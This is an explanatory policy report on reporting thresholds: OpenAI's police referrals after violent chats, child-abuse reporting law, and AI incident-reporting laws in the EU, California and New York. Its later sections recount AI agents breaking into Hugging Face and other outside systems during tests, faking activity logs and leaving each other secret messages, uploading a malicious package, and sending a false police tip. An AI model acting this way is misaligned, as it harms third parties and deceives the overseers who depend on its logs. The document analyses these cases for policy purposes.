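OpenAI did give a number, but almost nothing to compare it with. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the company didn't disclose an earlier quarter's total, the countries involved, or how many referrals led to arrests or charges. Without an earlier total, outsiders can't tell whether the looser criteria doubled referrals or barely changed them. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) notes that OpenAI also left out how many accounts it had banned.

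OpenAI publishes more about requests from the authorities than about its own referrals to them. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 government requests for account content and disclosed data in response to 62. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data for one. A similar table for its own referrals could show how many led to a police visit, an arrest, a charge or no action.

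OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. The reports will include "relevant data", but the company hasn't committed to publishing error rates or outcomes.

OpenAI would find it hard to calculate error rates for its police referrals even if it tried. If the police visit someone after a referral and no attack follows, it is hard to tell whether the visit prevented one or the person was never going to attack. A successful referral therefore looks much like a false alarm. Misses are easier to recognize, but only after somebody has been hurt and investigators have traced the attacker's account. OpenAI could still report what officers found, such as a weapon, a written plan or evidence that the chats were for a screenplay.

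In the same announcement, OpenAI described several steps short of a referral. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause an account after several such chats. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that teenagers will get less practical information about weapons, even when a question appears harmless. OpenAI is knowingly accepting false alarms with this restriction, which is easier to defend when the harm is an unanswered question. Since July, OpenAI has also notified parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence.

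Most of these steps are milder than a ban, so OpenAI can use them in response to weaker signs of violence. Only the notice to parents goes further than a ban, and it works only for teenagers whose parents have linked accounts. For an adult like the Brazilian farmer below, OpenAI has announced no step between a ban and a call to the police.

### The man held for 54 days

To support its claim that referrals disrupt violent plots, OpenAI linked to two news reports. One is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. The authorities accuse him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. According to Rijo, OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from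 his son.

His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a lot. If the chatbot had proposed a crime story and the man was playing a part in it, his messages alone might read like a real plan. If ChatGPT had refused and urged him to get help, but he had carried on, the full record would look worse for him.

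OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, credits the arrest with preventing potential harm. It is too early to count the case as a catch or a false alarm. The referral may have saved a child's life if the accusation is true, but if it is false, an innocent man lost nearly two months of freedom and contact with his son, which is much worse than the "distress" OpenAI mentioned in February. The dates also fit badly with OpenAI's use of the case. Fifty-four days before 13 August is 20 June, so the referral probably came before the quarter in which OpenAI counted its 200.

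A case in the United States seems clearer. Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested* describes a man who reportedly told ChatGPT whom he would kill, by when and with what, and who was also harassing the woman by phone. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. The conversation included a target, means and timing, so it would probably have met even the old criteria. He was out on bail soon after his arrest but lost his job, so a referral can have lasting effects before any court reaches a verdict.

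Civil libertarians have reason to worry about more than individual mistakes, because referrals bypass the legal process that police normally need to obtain someone's private conversations. A company employee decides whether to hand over the incriminating part. OpenAI lets users appeal a ban, but an appeal to OpenAI can't undo an arrest. The same report might also lead to a welfare check in one country and a beating in another, so a single worldwide threshold implies very different trade-offs between the harm of false alarms and the harm of misses.

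Referrals may also change what people are willing to type. OpenAI acknowledges that people bring fear, anger and fictional violence to ChatGPT. Someone troubled by violent thoughts might stop talking about them if OpenAI could report the conversation to the police, and would then miss any advice to see a professional. Lowering the threshold for referrals could cause some violence as well as prevent it. Nobody seems to know how large this effect is, but it gives OpenAI a reason besides its reputation to keep referrals rare.

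### Where the law sets the duty

OpenAI decides for itself when to report a threat of violence, but US law requires online providers to report any apparent child sexual abuse material they know of on their services. These reports go to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports from January to June 2026, or about 700 a day.

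That is more than 300 times the daily rate of referrals for violence, but the two counts measure different things. OpenAI says it may submit several reports about one user or image, and that the total includes follow-up reports. The law is also only one reason for the gap. Possessing the material is a crime, so a report describes something that has already happened, while a report of planned violence is a prediction about what a person will do. Software can also match a known image almost perfectly.

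NCMEC reviews the reports before sending them to the police, whereas OpenAI sends its referrals for violence straight to law enforcement. A similar clearing house for threats could screen out some false alarms before police visited anyone. Canadian officials and Altman reportedly discussed a similar arrangement in February, in which Canadian experts would assess flagged conversations.

Giansante (2026), in *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, argues that Canada should legally require AI companies to report threats, just as banks must report suspicious transactions and health professionals must report dangerous patients. Giansante sees no reason to trust these companies to set their own standard when they face no consequences for getting it wrong. David Eby, British Columbia's premier, has also called it unacceptable for companies to decide alone whether to report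 a threat.

The objection to letting companies set the threshold is strong, because the people killed in Tumbler Ridge had no say in it. Giansante's claim that companies' incentives favour inaction was probably true in June 2025, but it is less obviously true after one miss led to 38 lawsuits. A legal duty would have to be designed so that it didn't push companies into raising too many false alarms.

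### Penalties, immunity and overload

American law on child abuse material makes a miss more expensive for the company and a false alarm less so. Amendments in 2024 set fines of up to $850,000 for a large provider's first knowing and wilful failure to report, and up to $1 million for later ones. The law also shields providers from most legal claims over the reports they make, unless they act with malice or recklessness.

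A penalty for misses and immunity for false alarms can have a strong combined effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a miss costs a company 50 units in lawsuits and bad publicity, and a false alarm costs it 5. If the penalty adds 50 units, a miss now costs 100. If immunity removes nine-tenths of the cost of a false alarm, that cost falls to 0.5.

| Law | Cost of a miss | Cost of a false alarm | Company's ratio | Reports if the chance of danger is above |
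|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 5 | 10 | 9.1% |
| Penalty only | 100 | 5 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Immunity only | 50 | 0.5 | 100 | 1.0% |
| Both | 100 | 0.5 | 200 | 0.5% |

Immunity has a bigger effect here than a penalty, although a penalty sounds harsher. This comparison leaves out police time and the harm to somebody wrongly reported. A legislature that adopts both measures without considering those harms will unintentionally set the balance between false alarms and misses.

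The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that if the fines for missing a suspicious transaction are too high, banks report so many ordinary ones that the authorities can't find the important reports. He suggested lower fines and a fee for each report, so that a false alarm would cost the bank more. In the example above, a fee of 0.5 units would double the cost of a false alarm and raise the threshold from 0.5% back to 1.0%.

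Child abuse reports have caused a similar problem. Researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory found in 2024 that the number of CyberTipline reports overwhelmed American police. Officers struggled even more to decide which reports to investigate first, because two could look the same when only one would lead to a child in danger.

When police receive more reports than they can investigate, they may miss more attackers. Suppose they can properly investigate 1,000 referrals a year. With a high threshold, companies refer 1,000 people, eight of whom are planning an attack, and the police find all eight. With a low threshold, companies refer 20,000 people, 16 of whom are planning an attack. If officers can't tell the referrals apart and pick 1,000 at random, they will find 0.8 attackers on average, a tenth as many as with the high threshold, even though companies reported twice as many.

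This result depends on the police choosing at random. If companies ranked their referrals by risk, officers could start with the same 1,000 people as before and lose nothing. A duty to report threats would work better if it required a company to send its estimate of the danger and the whole conversation, including the chatbot's replies. More investigators would help too. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026) announced both support for police who work on these cases and a new detection tool, which could increase the number of reports.

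The American law requires providers to report child abuse material they know about, but not to search for it. If a law on violent threats worked the same way, a company could avoid penalties by reporting more or by scanning less. OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge account because it had chosen to scan for violence. To keep companies from scanning less, lawmakers would have to require some scanning, which would reduce every user's privacy. OpenAI gave the loss of privacy as a reason for its high threshold for reporting.

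## Laws on reporting AI incidents

Companies file incident reports to tell a government what their own AI systems have done, whereas police referrals concern what a user might do. California has required incident reports from the developers of the largest models since 1 January 2026, and New York will require them from 1 January 2027. The European Union has one reporting duty for general-purpose models and another for high-risk systems, and it postponed the second duty in July 2026. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

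A false alarm wastes the time of the company's staff and of the official who reads the report, while a miss leaves the government uninformed about a serious event, or informed too late to act. Legislators set the balance through five features of the law:

- how it defines an incident
- how certain a company must be that one has happened
- how soon the company has to report
- what the company risks by staying silent
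- how the law protects people who report

Suppose a developer notices 50 suspicious events a year, five of which are serious. One law requires a report within 15 days of confirming a serious incident. The developer confirms only three of the five, so the government receives no false alarms but misses two serious incidents. Another law requires a report within 72 hours of a reasonable suspicion. Under that law, the developer reports all five serious events and 15 false alarms.

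The second law catches two more incidents than the first but adds 15 false alarms, so a legislature that prefers it treats a miss as at least 7.5 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is easy to defend when reports are short, as in California, which requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved internal use of a model.

### The duties compared

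| | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or other listed serious harm | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Key definitions follow California's |
| Certainty | Reasonable likelihood that the system caused it | Reasonable suspicion that the model caused it | Discovery of an incident | Reasonable belief |
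| Deadline | 2, 10 or 15 days | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | Member states decide | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition covers a case where a patient dies because a doctor relied on a hospital system that misread a scan.

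Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report within 15 days of learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

These rules were due to start in August 2026. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July and set fixed delays for high-risk systems, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Forkast gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, the delay probably postpones incident reports too. In June only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated the authorities that oversee the Act, so some companies might not have known where to send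 a report.

Article 55 already requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission, and OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. It gives providers two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other harms. The July amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office more to supervise, including AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model. The office will receive serious-incident reports as part of that role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

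In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception in a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

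A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A cyberattack by a model that did $900 million of damage and hurt nobody would therefore apparently fall outside the second kind of incident. Only the fourth kind covers events that have not yet done harm.

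New York's law uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The main difference is timing. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, California and the EU code both set shorter deadlines for more severe incidents. New York requires all reports to the state within 72 hours.

### From possible harm to actual harm

The California bill originally covered more than the final law does. The table compares that law with the draft of 8 July 2025, as summarized in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

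| Event | July 2025 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to a model's weights | Always an incident | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | Death, injury or financial or property damage | Death or bodily injury |
| Deceiving the developer outside a test for deception | Always an incident | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

(One change went the other way. The draft set the limit for a catastrophic risk at 100 casualties, and the final law lowered it to 50.)

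In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", partly by covering some kinds of incident only when they actually cause harm. They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weaker law to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee doesn't say who asked for the narrower definition.

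It does quote a letter in which the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups object to many parts of the bill, including its focus on large developers, its protection of trade secrets and its whistleblower rules. On incident reporting, the groups argued that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. That is a fair point, but the law lets a company amend its first report. The groups also called a $1 million fine excessive for what could be a paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Anthropic supported the bill, including the 15-day deadline.

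The EU narrowed its definition in much the same way. The Commission's 2021 proposal included incidents that "might have led or might lead" to serious harm. The member states removed those words from their version in 2022, and the final Act also omits them, with no explanation in its recitals.

In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that covered cases where a model acted without a user's request, if this gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul wanted California's text instead and reportedly threatened to veto the bill otherwise, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Hochul and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed to replace much of it with California's language.

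The legislature did get its way on the deadline and on how certain an incident must be before it is reported. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline and reports only of incidents that had definitely happened. The agreed version requires a report within 72 hours, and a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred is enough. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* lists the deadline among the most contentious points. Hochul signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). New York will probably get faster and less certain reports than California, but about the same few kinds of event.

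### The break-in at Hugging Face

In late July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives California's AI incident reports, said the break-in "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The office later said the law isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

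No injuries were reported, and nothing published suggests $1 billion of damage, so only the fourth kind of incident, deceiving the developer, could apply. Whether it does is less clear than the official's answer implies. In late August, the research organizations METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks like deceiving the developer to get around its monitoring.

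The exception for tests may not help OpenAI either, because it applies only to a test designed to elicit the deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking. If so, whether OpenAI had to report the episode depends on whether it showed "materially increased catastrophic risk", and the law doesn't specify how large an increase is material. Under the July 2025 draft, the faked logs alone would probably have required a report.

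Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. He has an interest in saying so, since Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Wiener is running for Congress partly on AI safety. But the case shows the limits of voluntary disclosure. OpenAI restricted the outside investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company had responded.

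In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or testing. Developers would have to monitor for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise confidential information. The word "could" would restore some of the near misses that the legislature removed in 2025.

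Under the EU code, a cyberattack by a model can count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting deadline. It is less clear whether the code covers an attack by a model in internal testing, because the Act's duties apply to companies that put models on the EU market. That question is more pressing for an earlier incident, in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website in May, according to a Reuters report cited by Mission Local. The public didn't learn about it until September.

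### Anthropic's break-ins and the Philadelphia tip

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the company explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

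Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. If that is right, they don't meet SB 53's fourth definition, and without an injury they don't meet the first or third. But Anthropic made this finding about its own models, so whether a developer has to report an incident can depend on the developer's own investigation.

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 also sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where it was eventually marked as spam. Anthropic publicly described such unintended actions on 9 October. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

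None of the laws covers this event. Nobody was hurt, the model didn't break into anything, and there is no sign that it deceived Anthropic. Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below California's computing threshold, in which case the law only encourages a report. Even if detectives had gone to an innocent person's home because of the tip, California wouldn't have required a report unless somebody was physically hurt.

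A shorter deadline might not have helped the police much either. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly has longer to report it. If Anthropic didn't know about the tip for most of the two months, even New York's 72-hour deadline would have made little difference.

| Event | SB 53 | SB 53, July 2025 draft | EU code of practice | OpenAI's proposed wording |
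|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | No, according to the state | Probably | Possibly | Yes |
| Anthropic's four break-ins | Apparently not | Possibly, if they damaged property | Possibly | Yes, if they put confidential data at risk |
| Philadelphia tip | No | No | No | No |

New York's law wasn't in force for any of these events, and with California's definitions it would probably have led to the same results as SB 53.

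### Near misses in aviation and medicine

A near miss is an event that could have done serious harm but didn't. If one break-in in 100 leads to serious harm, a law that requires reports only of serious harm will produce its first report after 100 break-ins on average. Requiring reports of near misses too would give officials an average of 99 earlier chances to find the fault. It would also help them estimate the base rate, which outsiders lack for almost every threshold in AI safety.

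NASA has collected reports of aviation near misses since 1976 through its Aviation Safety Reporting System, which receives roughly 100,000 reports in a normal year from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes names before sharing the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and can punish pilots, doesn't run the system, but it generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reported it within ten days.

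Even so, many incidents go unreported. In a 2009 study for the FAA, Richard Dolbeer estimated that airports and airlines reported 39% of bird and other wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft between 2004 and 2008, up from 20% in the early 1990s. Dolbeer considered 39% enough to follow national trends. Incomplete reporting can be useful for tracking trends if the reported share is known, but it is much less useful for catching a particular dangerous event.

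Under-reporting is worse in medicine. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only 14% of the events that harmed Medicare patients. Staff hadn't recognized another 61% as reportable, and the remaining 25% were of a kind they usually reported but hadn't this time. Staff therefore missed more than twice as many events because of the definition of a reportable event, or how they understood it, as because they failed to follow it. In 2006, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of drug side effects and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

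Over-reporting is also common when the deadline is short. European data protection law gives organizations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. Four months after the law took effect in 2018, James Dipple-Johnstone, the UK regulator's deputy commissioner, said the regulator's phone line was getting about 500 calls a week. In about a third of them, the caller decided after talking to staff that the breach didn't need reporting. A third seems tolerable when a phone call is enough to settle whether a breach needs reporting.

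Only a handful of companies train models above California's threshold, but their agents carry out enormous numbers of tasks. If companies had to report every action a model took without permission, regulators could receive thousands of trivial reports. A rule limited to break-ins into outside systems would have produced perhaps a dozen reports from the events disclosed in the summer of 2026. California could also let companies report less serious events as totals. SB 53 already requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months.

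*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users. SB 53 lets anyone report an incident. The emergency office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, so it could leave a report from a victim such as Hugging Face unread. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law, lists how to triage incident information among the choices California still has to make.

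### What silence costs

California's fine is small for the companies that have to pay it. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the fine applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. If the state had a one in ten chance of discovering a hidden incident, the expected fine would be at most $100,000, or 0.02% of revenue for the smallest of these companies. Publicly admitting that a model had hacked somebody could easily cost more. The EU's maximum fine for a company with annual revenue of €10 billion would be €300 million, so with the same chance of discovery the expected fine would be up to €30 million.

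New York's original bill set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced lower maximums of $1 million and $3 million. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and IRMI notes that it gives private parties no right to sue.

With fines this low, the state depends heavily on employees to reveal what a company hides. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Legislators removed contractors from this protection in September 2025. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* adds that outside evaluators are also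 unprotected, although they may be the first to see a model misbehave. New York's final law omits whistleblower protection, according to MultiState. The EU's AI Act extends the bloc's general whistleblower rules to people who report violations of the Act.

None of these regimes gives companies anything like the pilots' waiver. SB 53 does keep incident reports confidential. The public can't obtain them through records requests, and the versions legislators see may be redacted to protect trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). Confidentiality makes reporting less risky for a company, which should reduce misses, but it also prevents outsiders from checking where officials set the threshold.

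### What the regulators publish

California hasn't published a count of incident reports. The emergency office's first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. As of August 2026, no summary had been filed, according to the entry in the state's register of required reports, the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The office's page for submitting reports, Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, gives no total. The AI Act and the EU code don't require regulators to publish counts.

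A low number in January would be hard to interpret. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. If the office has received no reports, the companies may have had no qualifying incidents, failed to notice some that occurred, or decided for themselves that events like the one at Hugging Face didn't qualify.

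The law requires only that the summary contain anonymized, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents the office has reviewed. The office could also state how many reports it received and how many it judged not to qualify. The second number would be a rough count of false alarms. To estimate misses, it could list the incidents it learned about from the news before any developer reported them.
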